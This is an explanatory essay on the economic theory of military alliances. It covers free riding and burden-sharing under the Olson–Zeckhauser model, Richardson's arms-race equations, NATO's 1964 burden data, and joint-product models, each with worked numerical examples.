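# Free riding and burden-sharing in alliances, and what pooled arms do to an arms race

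## Why an ally's weapons can replace one's own

A military alliance is an agreement between countries to defend one another, and it changes how much each has reason to spend on arms. Suppose two countries of the same size face one enemy, and each would spend 90 billion a year on its forces if it were alone. Once they agree to fight together, an attacker has to face both armies, so each country has twice the protection it was willing to pay for and can afford to cut its spending. If both cut to 60 billion, the enemy faces forces costing 120 billion, which is more than either country had alone but less than their earlier total of 180 billion. Each country is safer and saves 30 billion a year.

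The numbers are only illustrative, but Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) used this case in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* to explain why countries form alliances at all. It also shows how most quarrels between allies start. Each country's cut makes sense only because the other is still arming, and each would gain if the other armed more. Economists call it free riding when a country spends less on a shared good because others' spending already provides it. Burden-sharing is how allies divide the cost of their common effort, whether by agreement or by default.

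Belgium and the Netherlands take turns keeping two fighter jets on standby to intercept suspicious aircraft. Belgian Defence says the pair on duty covers both countries and Luxembourg, which takes no turns. The arrangement began on 1 January 2017 with four-month turns, according to Air & Cosmos International's *Belgium, Netherlands begin shared policing of Benelux airspace*. While the Dutch jets are on duty, Belgium doesn't need a pair of its own for this job.

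### Defence as a public good

An ally's weapons can replace a country's own because deterrence is close to a pure public good. A group cannot shut any of its members out of such a good, and one member can use it without leaving less for the others. Street lighting is a common example. Similarly, a threat that stops an enemy from attacking one country can often stop it from attacking two at little extra cost. Olson and Zeckhauser reckoned that once NATO (the North Atlantic alliance of the United States, Canada and much of Europe) had provided for the defence of Germany and France, defending Belgium against a Soviet attack cost almost nothing more.

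They made a more cautious claim about fighting. If deterrence fails and armies have to hold ground, defending more territory normally takes more troops, especially where it borders the enemy. So how "pure" the public good is depends partly on what the weapons are for, and allies can share a nuclear threat much more easily than a brigade in a trench.

Olson and Zeckhauser gave several reasons why allies can't simply refuse to protect a country that won't pay. A treaty usually binds its members to defend one another without fixing how they will split the bill, so the larger countries give up their best bargaining threat by signing. Even without a treaty, a country that lets a friendly neighbour fall strengthens its own enemy. Geography also makes some countries hard to exclude. A country behind an allied buffer state is protected whether or not it joins the alliance, and may prefer to stay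 out to avoid the dues.

Spillin is the defence that an ally receives from the other allies' spending. In the opening case, each country gets a spillin of 60. Spillin never appears in a budget, which is one reason arguments about who owes what are so hard to settle. Each country's burden, meaning its defence spending as a share of national income, does appear. NATO (2026) defines defence spending to include troops, equipment, military pensions and research, but not civil defence. When one ally gives another military aid, only the donor counts it as defence spending.

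A country's military burden, the share of gross domestic product it spends on defence, can give a very different picture from the amount it spends. *Defence Spending* (2026), a digest of NATO's estimates for the year by the Estonian think tank ICDS, lists burdens of 5.33% for Lithuania and 1.61% for Slovenia. The United States has a lower burden than Lithuania, at somewhat over 3%, but spends about $850 billion, compared with $634 billion for Canada and all the European allies together. A low burden doesn't prove that a country is free riding. It may spend little because its allies protect it or because it feels little threat.

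### Reaction functions, and where they lead

To tell those two explanations apart, one has to know how much a country would spend if its allies spent more or less. Its reaction function gives this amount for each level of other countries' spending.

Olson and Zeckhauser derived this substitution by treating spillin, the defence a country receives from its ally, as a kind of income. An ally that provides 60 worth of defence has in effect given the country 60 to spend. A country with more money usually buys a bit more defence and a bit more of everything else. Suppose a country that would spend 90 without an ally's help takes half of any spillin as extra security and half as savings. Its own spending is then 90 minus half of its ally's, so it spends 70 when the ally spends 40 and nothing when the ally spends 180. Beyond that point, it would sell some of its protection if it could.

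The ally has a reaction function too, so each country adjusts to the other until they settle. If the first country starts at 90, the second wants only 45. The first then wants 67.5, the second responds with 56.25, and so on in shrinking steps until both stop at 60. This is a Nash equilibrium (after the mathematician John Nash), a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing alone.

Both countries could do better than 60 each. Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient, after Vilfredo Pareto, when nobody can gain without someone else losing, and this one isn't. At 60 each, one more unit of defence is worth to the country buying it just what it costs. But a unit that either country buys protects both. If they agreed to buy one more each, each would pay for one and get the benefit of two, though neither will buy the extra unit alone.

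The difference between the two ideas is easier to see when each country has only two choices. In *The Cold War*, a lecture on burden-sharing, Harrison (2019) supposes that two countries can each defend the whole region or only their own homeland. Defending the region benefits both equally, whoever pays, and they split the cost if both take part. In this example, the benefit is 6 for each country and the cost is 8. The first number in each cell is the first country's net gain.

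| | Second country defends the region | Second country defends its homeland |
|---|---|---|
| **First country defends the region** | 2, 2 | −2, 6 |
| **First country defends its homeland** | 6, −2 | 0, 0 |

The first country does better by staying at home whatever the second does. It gets 6 instead of 2 if the second goes, and 0 instead of −2 if the second stays at home too. The same is true for the second country, so both stay at home and get nothing. That is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both would prefer the top left cell. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard example of sensible individual choices that leave everyone worse off.

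It takes a particular range of costs to produce it, however. Cut the cost from 8 to 4 and either country would now defend the region alone, since 6 minus 4 is still better than nothing. There are then two equilibria, and in each of them one country does all the work for a gain of 2 while the other sits back and collects 6. The region has its defence, and the outcome is even Pareto efficient, because splitting the cost would take 2 away from the free rider. What's wrong with it is the division. An alliance can therefore have too little defence, or a lopsided bill, and a cure for one needn't cure the other. (Olson and Zeckhauser's own model predicts both at once, with the larger allies paying more than their share.)

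### The enemy's side: Richardson's equations

Nothing so far has allowed the enemy to respond. The best-known description of how it might comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who made his name in the mathematics of weather. He began putting the causes of war into equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War, as Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, recounts. There are two equations, one for each of two hostile nations:

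dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the first nation's level of arms and y the second's. The left-hand side, dx/dt, is the speed at which the first nation's arms are growing at a given moment; when it is negative they are shrinking. Three things on the right determine that speed:

- **ky** is the response to the rival. The more arms the second nation has, the faster the first one adds to its own, and k measures how strongly it responds.
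- **ax** is the drag of the nation's own arsenal, which Richardson put down to fatigue and expense. The more it already has, the harder it is to keep adding.
- **g** is grievance, a constant push that has nothing to do with anybody's current weapons. It is positive for a nation with a grudge and negative for a contented one.

The second equation works the same way, with l for the response, b for the drag and h for the grievance. Richardson deliberately left the nations unnamed because, as he wrote in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), the motives are supposed to be common to mankind, and only the values of the constants differ between nations.

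Some consequences of the equations are clear without solving them. If neither nation has arms or grievances, both stay disarmed. If they scrap all their arms but keep their grievances, their arms levels, x and y, drop to zero but immediately start to rise again, because the grievance terms, g and h, remain. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes on the equations, quotes Richardson's conclusion that mutual disarmament without satisfaction is not permanent.

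A race settles down if the other four constants satisfy ab > kl, meaning that the product of the two drags exceeds the product of the two responses. If the second nation adds a unit of arms, the first will eventually hold k/a more units than it otherwise would, because at that point the extra drag cancels the extra alarm. Each of those units leads the second nation to hold l/b more, so the original unit leads it to add a further kl/ab units. If that number is less than one, each round of increases is smaller than the last and the race dies down to a steady level. If it is more than one, each round is larger.

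If both drags are 0.4 a year, both responses 0.2 and both grievances 10, each unit a nation adds prompts its rival to arm, which leads the first nation to add another quarter of a unit. Both arsenals settle at 50. If both responses rise to 0.5 and nothing else changes, both arsenals grow by 15 a year at 50 and by 16.5 a year at 65, and the pace keeps rising. Richardson thought such a race could end in war, though Smith points out that it could in principle end in bankruptcy instead.

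Reaction functions describe how allies respond to each other's arms, just as they do for Richardson's rivals. Setting dx/dt to zero in his first equation gives the level at which the first nation will rest for each level of its rival's arms. Among allies who treat defence as a shared good, one country's arms go down when the other's go up, whereas the arms of Richardson's rivals go up together. Harrison uses this difference to test who is really allied with whom, whatever their leaders may say in public. If a country raises its defence effort for reasons of its own and another country's effort falls, the second is behaving as an ally; if the second country's effort rises, it is behaving as an adversary. The test is risky to apply to raw budgets, because two true allies may both spend more in a year when their common enemy does.

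### What each theory leaves out

That last difficulty comes from how the two theories have divided the subject. Alliance theory usually takes the enemy's arms as fixed. In the opening case the two countries end up safer because 120 is more than 90, but this assumes that the enemy does not respond to the larger force. If it adds arms of its own, some of the new safety disappears and both allies will want to spend more than 60. The earlier conclusion that both allies would gain if each bought one more unit may also fail if the enemy matches the increase. Bruce (1989), in *Defence Expenditures by Countries in Allied and Adversarial Relationships*, is an exception. He added the cost of an arms race to Olson and Zeckhauser's framework and found that a treaty to raise an alliance's spending can leave its members worse off.

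Richardson's two equations, by contrast, include a rival but no ally, so they don't allow for one country spending less because a friend is spending more. Richardson (1938) wrote of "groups of nations" in *The Arms Race of 1909–13* and added each group's budgets together. He treated France and Russia as one nation, whose spending rose from £115.3 million in 1909 to £166.7 million in 1913, and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other, whose spending rose from £83.9 million to £122.3 million. He assumed that the two sides had equal responses and equal drags, then compared their combined spending with how fast it was growing. The points fell almost exactly on a straight line, and its slope implied that response exceeded drag by about 0.73 a year, which puts the race well on the explosive side of the condition.

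The fit is less impressive than it looks because there were only four points. Smith also objects more generally that growth of this shape could equally come from pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry with influence in government, without any country reacting to another. He reports that most surveys of later work find limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type in the spending of real rivals. That is a reason to use the equations to organise the argument about who responds to whom, and to be wary of any forecast made with them.

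The two theories also rest on different assumptions about how governments decide. Olson and Zeckhauser's countries weigh costs and benefits and choose the best option available. Richardson described his equations as an account of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The two can be partly reconciled. For example, the constant a can represent the speed at which a government moves towards a level of arms it has chosen deliberately. But the constants then mean something different, so estimates of them must be interpreted differently.

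For races between blocs (groups of allied countries facing a common rival or rival group), the more serious problem comes from adding the allies' spending together. A combined total for France and Russia doesn't show whether either spent less because of the other. If so, the bloc's response to Germany depended on the bargain between the two allies as well as on their fear of Germany. John Conybeare and Todd Sandler looked for free riding in the European alliances of 1880 to 1914 and found that most of the great powers treated their formal allies as rivals. As Harrison summarises it, the evidence of free riding was limited to France and Russia.

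## The Olson–Zeckhauser model: too little defence, unequally paid for

Whether France armed less because of Russia depends on how allies respond to one another, which is what Olson and Zeckhauser modelled. They began in the summer of 1965 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation working for the US Defense Department. Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, recalls that their assignment was to find an argument to show America's allies why they should spend more on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that each government would follow its own country's interest, and worked out how much it would then choose to spend.

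### How much each ally buys

An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Suppose a country's welfare, U, depends on the private goods it has left after paying for its forces and on the total defence that it and its ally provide:

U = 0.9 ln(private goods) + 0.1 ln(total defence)

Because of the logarithm, ln, each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. A country with this formula and no allies does best by spending 10% of its income on defence, so with an income of 100 it spends 10.

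Now give it an ally that spends 5. With this spillin, the country behaves as if its income were 105. It wants a tenth of that, 10.5, in the form of defence. It already has 5 from its ally, so it buys 5.5. The general rule is:

own spending = 0.1 × income − 0.9 × allies' spending

If the answer is below zero, the country spends nothing. Otherwise, for every extra unit of defence its allies provide, it cuts its own by nine tenths of a unit, so its total protection rises by a tenth. Its reaction curve, which plots its spending against theirs, therefore slopes down.

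Suppose the ally has the same formula and an income of 95. Alone, the two countries would spend 10 and 9.5. As allies, they settle where their reaction curves cross, at about 7.6 and 2.6. The table compares this case with those of an equally rich ally and one half as rich. The last column gives the efficient total, which the next part explains.

| Incomes | Spending | Burdens | Total defence | Efficient total |
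|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 5.3 and 5.3 | 5.3% and 5.3% | 10.5 | 20 |
| 100 and 95 | 7.6 and 2.6 | 7.6% and 2.8% | 10.3 | 19.5 |
| 100 and 50 | 10 and 0 | 10% and 0% | 10 | 15 |

A 5% gap in income produces an almost threefold gap in defence spending. With this formula, a country that contributes anything buys defence until its private goods are nine times the two countries' total defence. That total is the same for both, so both end up with private goods of 92.4, and the richer country spends all its extra income on the common defence. An ally with an income of 90 or less pays nothing, because the 10 that the richer country buys for itself is already enough for both.

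In Olson and Zeckhauser's general account of this last case, if one ally wants far more defence than the other, their reaction curves never cross and the alliance ends up with exactly what the keener ally would have bought alone. When the curves do cross, the equilibrium is stable provided that countries buy more defence as they get richer. If they bought less as they got richer, each would cut its spending by more than one unit for every unit of spillin, and their adjustments would grow until one of them was paying for everything.

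### Why the total is too small

The most that a country would give up in other goods to get one more unit of defence is its marginal rate of substitution, or MRS. Each ally goes on buying until its own MRS has fallen to the marginal cost, MC, which is the cost of that next unit. If both allies contribute, they stop where

MRS₁ = MRS₂ = MC

Because the next unit protects both, the alliance has an efficient amount of defence only when

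MRS₁ + MRS₂ = MC

In the example, a unit of defence costs 1. When the countries with incomes of 100 and 95 stop at a total of 10.3, each still values another unit at 1, so that unit would be worth 2 to them together. Their combined valuation falls to 1 only when the total reaches 19.5, the efficient level, which is nearly twice as much. The shortfall grows as members are added: fourteen countries, each with an income of 100, would settle on a total of 11, when the efficient total would be 140.

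"Too little" here means too little by the members' own standards. Olson and Zeckhauser said they weren't calling for every alliance to spend more. They also deliberately left out the enemy's response. In the RAND version of the paper, they explained that rivals react to each other's arms whether or not there is an alliance, and that this has little to do with how allies interact.

Both countries could gain from more defence, but one obstacle to an agreement is deciding who pays. Suppose they agree on a total of 19.5 and split it in proportion to their incomes, paying 10 and 9.5. The richer country gains, but the poorer one is slightly worse off than when it paid 2.6, so it has good reason to refuse. A split of 12 and 7.5 would leave both better off, though the richer country would then spend 12% of its income on defence and its ally 7.9%.

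Chen and Zeckhauser (2016), in *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World*, found the same obstacle using a different formula and nations further apart in size. An efficient agreement that charged each nation according to how much it valued the good would have cut the small nation's net gain from 0.347 to 0.070. They concluded that negotiators should take the free-riding outcome as their starting point and share out only the improvement on it, since a small nation can fall back on that outcome if talks fail.

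### Why the larger ally pays more than its share

Olson and Zeckhauser explained the unequal burden with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. In their simplest version, the amount of defence a country wants doesn't depend on how much money it has left. Suppose Big would buy 10 units alone and Little would buy 5. If both kept buying that much after forming an alliance, they would share 15 units, and the last unit would be worth less to each country than it cost. Big therefore cuts back until the total is 10. Little still has twice what it would have bought alone, so it buys none and Big buys all 10.

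This result is weaker, but still holds, when demand for defence depends on income. Suppose Big has twice Little's population and income, so that people in the two countries are equally well off, and provides twice as much defence. Each person then has the same private goods and protection, and values another unit of defence equally. But Big has twice as many people, so the unit is worth twice as much to Big as a whole, while costing the same. If Little is content with the total, Big will want more.

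How unequally allies share the cost depends heavily on how much they cut their own spending in response to spillins. Each country in the worked example cuts its spending by nine tenths of the spillins it receives. If each cut its spending by only half the spillins, a country that would spend 90 alone and one that would spend 85.5 would spend 63 and 54, which is much closer to an even split.

The exploitation hypothesis is the prediction that large allies bear a more than proportional share of the cost. For Olson and Zeckhauser, the larger ally is the one that places the higher absolute value on the alliance's defence, which is usually but not always the one with the higher national income. If two countries have equal incomes and one of them borders the enemy, that one counts as larger and is expected to pay more. Feehan and Shrestha, in *Contributions to International Public Goods and the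 Notion of Country Size*, complain that the literature doesn't define size consistently and suggest adjusting national income for preferences. On their measure, countries that contribute are always larger than those that don't, but a larger contributor doesn't necessarily give more than a smaller one.

Olson and Zeckhauser allowed one important exception, for all-out war. A country may then put everything it can spare into its forces, so an ally's help doesn't lead it to cut its own effort at all. They called defence in that situation a "superior good", meaning one that absorbs the whole of any increase in income. This condition is hard to meet, because a country that spends a tenth of its income on defence would have to raise that spending by at least 10% whenever its income rose by 1%.

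Their example was Britain between 1941 and 1944, which kept up its war effort, and may have increased it, even as American mobilisation strengthened the Allied side. That fits the exception, but it is weak evidence, because Britain went from defending itself to preparing an invasion of Europe over the same years and needed larger forces anyway. Even where the exception holds, it removes only the tendency towards unequal burdens. Each ally still buys defence only until the next unit is worth no more to it than it costs, ignoring the benefit to the others, so the total remains too small.

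### The test on NATO in 1964

If the exploitation hypothesis is right, NATO's larger members should have had higher burdens. Olson and Zeckhauser tested this with 1964 figures, using gross national product (GNP) to measure size.

| Country | GNP, billions of dollars | Burden, % of GNP | Rank by GNP | Rank by burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 569.0 | 9.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Germany | 88.9 | 5.5 | 2 | 6 |
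| United Kingdom | 79.5 | 7.0 | 3 | 3 |
| France | 73.4 | 6.7 | 4 | 4 |
| Italy | 43.6 | 4.1 | 5 | 10 |
| Canada | 38.1 | 4.4 | 6 | 8 |
| Netherlands | 15.0 | 4.9 | 7 | 7 |
| Belgium | 13.4 | 3.7 | 8 | 12 |
| Denmark | 7.7 | 3.3 | 9 | 13 |
| Turkey | 6.7 | 5.8 | 10 | 5 |
| Norway | 5.6 | 3.9 | 11 | 11 |
| Greece | 4.3 | 4.2 | 12 | 9 |
| Portugal | 2.9 | 7.7 | 13 | 2 |
| Luxembourg | 0.5 | 1.7 | 14 | 14 |

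Olson and Zeckhauser compared the rankings by size and by burden using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.49. If size and burden were unrelated, chance would produce a figure at least that high about 4% of the time, so the result just passes the usual 5% test. It passes only because they counted only chance results in the direction they had predicted. Counting both directions roughly doubles the probability, and the result no longer passes.

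With only 14 countries, one or two can change the correlation substantially. Portugal was the outlier, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest burden, largely because it was fighting colonial wars in Africa. There is an obvious case for leaving it out, which raises the correlation to 0.73. But the correlation falls to 0.36 if either the United States or Luxembourg is left out, and to 0.19 if both are. So most of the pattern comes from the largest and smallest members, with little sign of a relationship among the countries in between.

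Olson and Zeckhauser made some further checks. Data for 1960 gave a correlation of 0.635, although these were the same countries only four years earlier. Allowing for income per person didn't weaken the relationship, so it wasn't simply that richer populations spent more. Outside NATO, they found a correlation of 0.404 between national income and how fully 97 members of the United Nations paid their assessed contributions. With that many countries, luck is a much less likely explanation. For foreign aid, one set of figures supported the hypothesis and another did not, and they drew no firm conclusion.

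The simple model fits the order of the burdens better than their sizes. The United States had about 60% of the group's combined GNP, and Germany, the next largest, had less than a sixth as much as the United States. In the worked example, an ally that much smaller pays nothing. Yet in 1964 all thirteen of America's partners in the table paid something, and several paid a lot. This pattern supports the direction of the prediction, but the smaller countries must also have had a reason to arm besides the shared benefit.

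Defence budgets are an imperfect measure too. They understate the cost of conscripts, whom governments pay less than they would have to pay volunteers, and they include spending on forces that have little to do with NATO, such as American troops in Asia.

A comparison of burdens in a single year also can't show whether one ally's spending causes another's to fall, which is what the model is about. So *Free-riding in alliances*, a later test on NATO, sets aside differences in the level of spending and examines how the smaller members responded to growth in American and Soviet spending.

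### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that armed forces produce only one thing, security for the whole alliance. If Portugal's army also serves Portugal's own purposes in Angola, Portugal has a reason to pay for it however well NATO protects Lisbon. Private benefits like this reduce both the shortfall in defence spending and the inequality in how members share the cost.

The shared benefit may be less secure than the model supposes. Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, made this point in a comment published with Olson and Zeckhauser (1967), *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency*. He argued that the United States could deny a European ally some of its protection by making its promise to defend that country less credible. An ally that worries about this will want its own forces, and he thought the worry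 was partly why France was building nuclear weapons.

The model also assumes that a unit of defence costs every ally the same, however much it buys. Olson and Zeckhauser recognised that a small country can often raise its first few battalions quite cheaply, before it has to call up people whom its economy needs. This would keep its spending above zero, but the burden can still be shared unfairly. In Chen and Zeckhauser's example, where costs rise steeply with each country's contribution, the small nation pays something, but a nation four times its size contributes sixteen times as much.

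When each country decides alone what to buy, the alliance gets too little defence. If some allies are better at producing defence than others, the alliance also gets it from the wrong places. In their 1967 paper, Olson and Zeckhauser imagined the United States providing NATO's missiles, Britain its navy and Turkey its infantry. Richard Cooper, an economist then at the State Department, replied that few countries would accept this. If deterrence failed, the allies' interests would start to diverge, and a country that had specialised in infantry would depend on others for everything else.

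In the model, each ally also treats the others' spending as fixed when it chooses its own. Palmer, in *Marginal utility, cooperation and free-riding*, contrasts this with a model in which "smart" states cooperate to hold the group together. Allies who look ahead in this way could bring their spending closer to the efficient level.

Who pays can also change when countries look ahead. In the worked example, either country would gain if it could commit in advance to spending nothing. If the poorer country did so, the richer would spend 10, and if the richer did so, the poorer would spend 9.5. So a large country that could make this commitment credible would free ride on the smaller one.

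Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that a large country could make its allies pay more by threatening to withhold its own forces. If the United States disarmed to put pressure on its allies, the Soviet Union might take advantage before they had time to respond, so the threat would be hard to believe. A large country also does itself more harm than a small one by withholding its forces, because it values them more. It has less to gain as well, since a small ally can't add much.

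Lastly, the model adds up the allies' forces as if money spent anywhere protected everyone equally. That assumption fails for a chain of radar stations, because an attacker can come through the weakest stretch. A rich country can't make up for a gap on its neighbour's coast by building a second station on its own coast.

Forces can also be worth more together than apart. Olson and Zeckhauser considered a small country that spends nothing on defence when it is alone, because it could never win, but spends something in an alliance, because its troops might tip the balance. They thought the case unlikely, because even a weak army can make a small country not worth attacking.

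### Free riders who pay

The term "free rider" suggests an ally that contributes nothing, which is an odd description of Turkey or the Netherlands in 1964. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* (1987) objects that, more than twenty years after Olson and Zeckhauser, it was still unclear what people meant when they called America's allies free riders. Politicians have continued to make the charge. Lanoszka, in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, cites Robert Gates, who complained as US defence secretary in 2011 that some nations seemed happy for American taxpayers to make up for cuts in European defence budgets.

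Zeckhauser has since changed his wording. He and Chen call it "cheap riding" when a country contributes something but less than efficiency requires, and his 2015 memoir calls the NATO partners "reduced-fare allies". The Cato Institute (2023) also prefers "cheap-riding", arguing that most allies get a subsidised ride rather than a free one.

The new term fits the model better. The poorer country in the worked example pays 2.6 instead of the 9.5 it would have paid alone, so it saves at its ally's expense but still pays something. The richer country also rides cheaply, since it spends 7.6 instead of 10.

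Olson and Zeckhauser called moral appeals to the allies inappropriate, because the differences in spending didn't come from differences in moral attitudes. They also called such appeals ineffective, because a small ally's low contribution was in its national interest, just as America's high one was in America's. They expected American pressure for "fair" shares to cause resentment and recommended changing the allies' incentives instead. Zeckhauser recalls that their superiors were extremely disappointed, because they had hoped for an argument they could use.

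None of this makes the division of costs fair, and Olson and Zeckhauser did not claim it was. They mentioned a doctoral thesis in which van Ypersele tried to judge fairness by working out what each NATO country would owe at the progressive rates of the British tax system. By that standard the smaller members were paying too little and the larger European ones too much, while the United States was paying about the right amount.

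The case against moral appeals is strongest when they ask a country to give something up for nothing in return. It applies less to a bargain in which everyone pays more and everyone gains. In Chen and Zeckhauser's example, both nations are better off if the large one raises its contribution by 20% and the small one doubles its own. Zeckhauser accepted in his memoir that the biggest member can sometimes press the others into spending more, especially when the sums are small and an appeal to fairness carries more weight.

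The United States may not always have wanted its allies to contribute more enough to give anything up for it. The Cato Institute argues that American policymakers have historically cared more about keeping control over their allies than about sharing the cost fairly. If that is right, Washington willingly bore part of its disproportionate share of the cost to keep that control.

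## Joint products: when military spending also buys private benefits

All thirteen of America's partners in the 1964 table paid for their own forces, although in the worked example allies so much smaller than America would have paid nothing. Economists explained the difference by dropping the assumption that an army produces only one thing. Joint products are several outputs of the same military spending. Allies share some of these outputs, while others benefit only the country that pays, as with Portugal's forces in Angola.

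Olson and Zeckhauser mentioned these national benefits only as a qualification, but they concluded from them that an alliance whose members distrust each other can end up better armed than a friendly one. Distrustful allies keep larger forces in case they fall out, and those forces also strengthen the alliance against its common enemy. However, such allies will coordinate less well.

Others built the qualification into a model. Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, count Van Ypersele's *Sharing the Defense Burden Among Western Allies* (1967) among the first studies to give defence spending several outputs. Sandler and Cauley (1975), in *On the Economic Theory of Alliances*, argued that some defence is an impure public good, because one ally's use can leave less for the others and because its owner can withhold it. They therefore asked how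 many members an alliance should have, a question that is easy to answer if an extra member takes nothing from the others. Murdoch and Sandler (1982), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of NATO*, showed that an ally's response to spillins depends partly on whether the outputs replace each other or work better together. Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, generalised the model and also applied it to savings and fisheries.

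### What a defence budget buys

Long-range nuclear missiles come closest to a pure public good, provided that the enemy believes the threat to use them. Their owner may be unable to exclude an ally from protection if an attack on that ally would also badly hurt the owner. The American troops and families living in West Germany, Britain and Italy during the Cold War made those allies hard to exclude, because a Soviet attack there would have killed Americans. Even so, the country that controls the launch decision gets extra benefits, because it can use that control to win concessions and doesn't have to trust another country's promise. Harrison gives this independence from others' promises as a reason that Britain, as well as France, built the bomb.

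Troops who have to hold ground are harder to share than a nuclear threat. Suppose an alliance has 100 battalions along 1,000 km of frontier, one for every 10 km. A new member brings another 250 km and no troops. Each battalion must now cover 12.5 km, so the older members have less protection. Economists call this force thinning. The newcomer would have to bring 25 battalions to prevent it. A government can also move its troops from an ally's border to its own, which it can't easily do with a nuclear threat.

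Geography can work in the other direction. Sandler and Murdoch imagine three square countries in a row, where each side of a square costs 1 to guard. Alone, each guards four sides, and together they spend 12. As allies they can stop guarding the two borders between them, which lowers the total to 8. The middle country can demand a large share of the savings, since nothing is saved without it. By the same reasoning, Sandler and Murdoch thought in 2000 that the Baltic states had little to offer NATO and were unlikely to get in. All three joined in 2004, so the members clearly cared about more than the cost of guarding borders.

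Some military spending helps only the country that pays for it. British operations against terrorism in Northern Ireland and the British garrison in the Falklands did little for Norway. Greece and Turkey built up forces on Cyprus largely against each other, although both belong to NATO.

The same brigade can move from one of these uses to another. *Reconsidering publicness in alliance defence expenditures* (2010) argues that military spending benefits the whole alliance if its members have common interests and are committed to one another, and otherwise mainly benefits the country that pays. The extent to which allies share a weapon's benefits therefore depends on their plans and promises as well as the weapon's range.

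### The two-output model

Suppose a country buys q units of arms and its allies buy s units, which is its spillin. Each unit yields α of private output, which only its owner enjoys, and β of deterrence, which all the allies share:

private output = αq

shared deterrence = β(q + s)

The country keeps buying until the next unit is worth just what it costs. If p is the price of a unit, it stops where

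α × MRS(private output) + β × MRS(shared deterrence) = p

Each MRS now refers to one more unit of that output. If α is zero, the first term disappears and the condition is the same as in Olson and Zeckhauser's model. If β is zero instead, the allies' arms make no difference and the country buys its forces as it would any private good.

The efficient rule for the alliance is to add up what the shared deterrence is worth to every ally and to count the private output only once, for its owner. A government deciding alone ignores what its allies gain but takes full account of its private output, so it leaves out a smaller share of the total benefit when α is larger relative to β.

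The earlier example needs only a small change to show the effect. Let α, β and the price all equal 1, and divide the old weight on defence equally between the two outputs:

U = 0.9 ln(private goods) + 0.05 ln(own arms) + 0.05 ln(total arms)

Private goods are still everything the country buys apart from arms. A country without allies still spends 10% of its income on defence, because its own arms are then the total. With an ally, it stops where

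0.9 / private goods = 0.05 / own arms + 0.05 / total arms

The left side is the welfare the country loses by giving up one more unit of private goods, and the right side is the welfare it gains from one more unit of arms. Solving both countries' equations together gives the figures below.

| Incomes | Spending, pure public good | Spending, joint products | Total, pure public good | Total, joint products | Efficient total |
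|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 5.3 and 5.3 | 7.69 and 7.69 | 10.5 | 15.4 | 20 |
| 100 and 95 | 7.6 and 2.6 | 7.78 and 7.22 | 10.3 | 15.0 | 19.5 |
| 100 and 50 | 10 and 0 | 8.75 and 3.31 | 10 | 12.1 | 15 |

With incomes of 100 and 50, the poorer ally used to pay nothing and now pays about 3.3. That is 6.6% of its income, compared with 8.7% for the richer ally, which still pays slightly more than its share. With incomes of 100 and 95, the two allies pay almost the same percentage.

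The formula guarantees that the poorer ally spends something, because it makes having no arms of its own unbearable. The more useful result is that each country now responds only weakly to the other's spending. In the pure model, a contributing ally cut its spending by nine tenths of any extra spillin. Near the new equilibrium, the richer country cuts its spending by about three tenths of the extra spillin and the poorer by less than a tenth. The poorer country cuts so little because it has few arms of its own, and its ally's arms can't supply the private output it gets from them.

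Private benefits also make an efficient agreement easier to reach. Suppose these two allies agreed to spend 10 and 5. In the pure model, the poorer one would need about 2.8 in compensation for giving up its free ride. With private benefits, it would need less than 0.1, because the arms it adds also benefit it privately.

Cornes and Sandler measure "easy riding" by dividing what countries spend by the efficient amount. For two equal countries, the ratio is 0.53 in the pure model and 0.77 in the joint-product model. The difference widens in a larger group. For fourteen countries with incomes of 100 each, the efficient total is 140. They would buy a total of 11 in the pure model, a ratio of 0.08, and 79 in the joint-product model, a ratio of 0.56.

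### When an ally's arms raise the value of one's own

In this example, a country still spends less when its ally spends more. But it can spend more instead if the two outputs are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. For example, troops who would lose their position within a day are worth more if allied aircraft can reach them in a few hours.

Cornes and Sandler test whether the shared and private outputs are complements by imagining a country that gets more of the shared output and the same private output, but loses enough of its other goods to be no better off. The outputs are complements if the country would now give up more of its other goods for private output than before.

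An extreme case shows what this can do to spending. Suppose own arms and total arms are useful only in combination, so that the last two terms of the formula become 0.1 ln(D), where D is either twice the country's own arms or the total, whichever is smaller. A country with an income of 100 then behaves like this:

| Ally spends | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country spends | 10 | 5.5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

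When the ally starts to arm, the country cuts its own spending, as in the pure model. But once the ally spends more than about 5.3, the country's own arms become the scarce input. It then matches its ally unit for unit until both spend 10, and goes no further because it has as much as it wants to pay for.

A reaction curve can also slope up without strong complementarity. A spillin makes a country better off, and a country that wants a lot more private output as it gets richer may buy more arms for that reason alone. In either case, allies who raise their spending in response to each other resemble Richardson's rivals. Cornes and Sandler's condition for that spending to settle down, which also resembles Richardson's, is that the product of the two countries' responses to an extra unit of each other's spending must be less than one.

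### The full-income test

Both models allow an ally to contribute something, so a positive military budget can't show which is right. A better test uses full income, which is a country's own income plus the value of the defence its allies provide.

In the pure model, only the sum of income and spillin matters, so a country with an income of 100 and a spillin of 5 ends up with the same 10.5 units of defence as one with an income of 105 and no spillin. In the joint-products example, the country with the spillin ends up with 13.3 units. Its ally has provided 5 units of the shared output but none of the private one, so the country buys 8.3 units itself instead of 5.5.

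Economists can therefore estimate how much total defence a country wants at each level of full income, then add spillins to the equation as a separate variable. If defence is a pure public good, that variable should have no effect.

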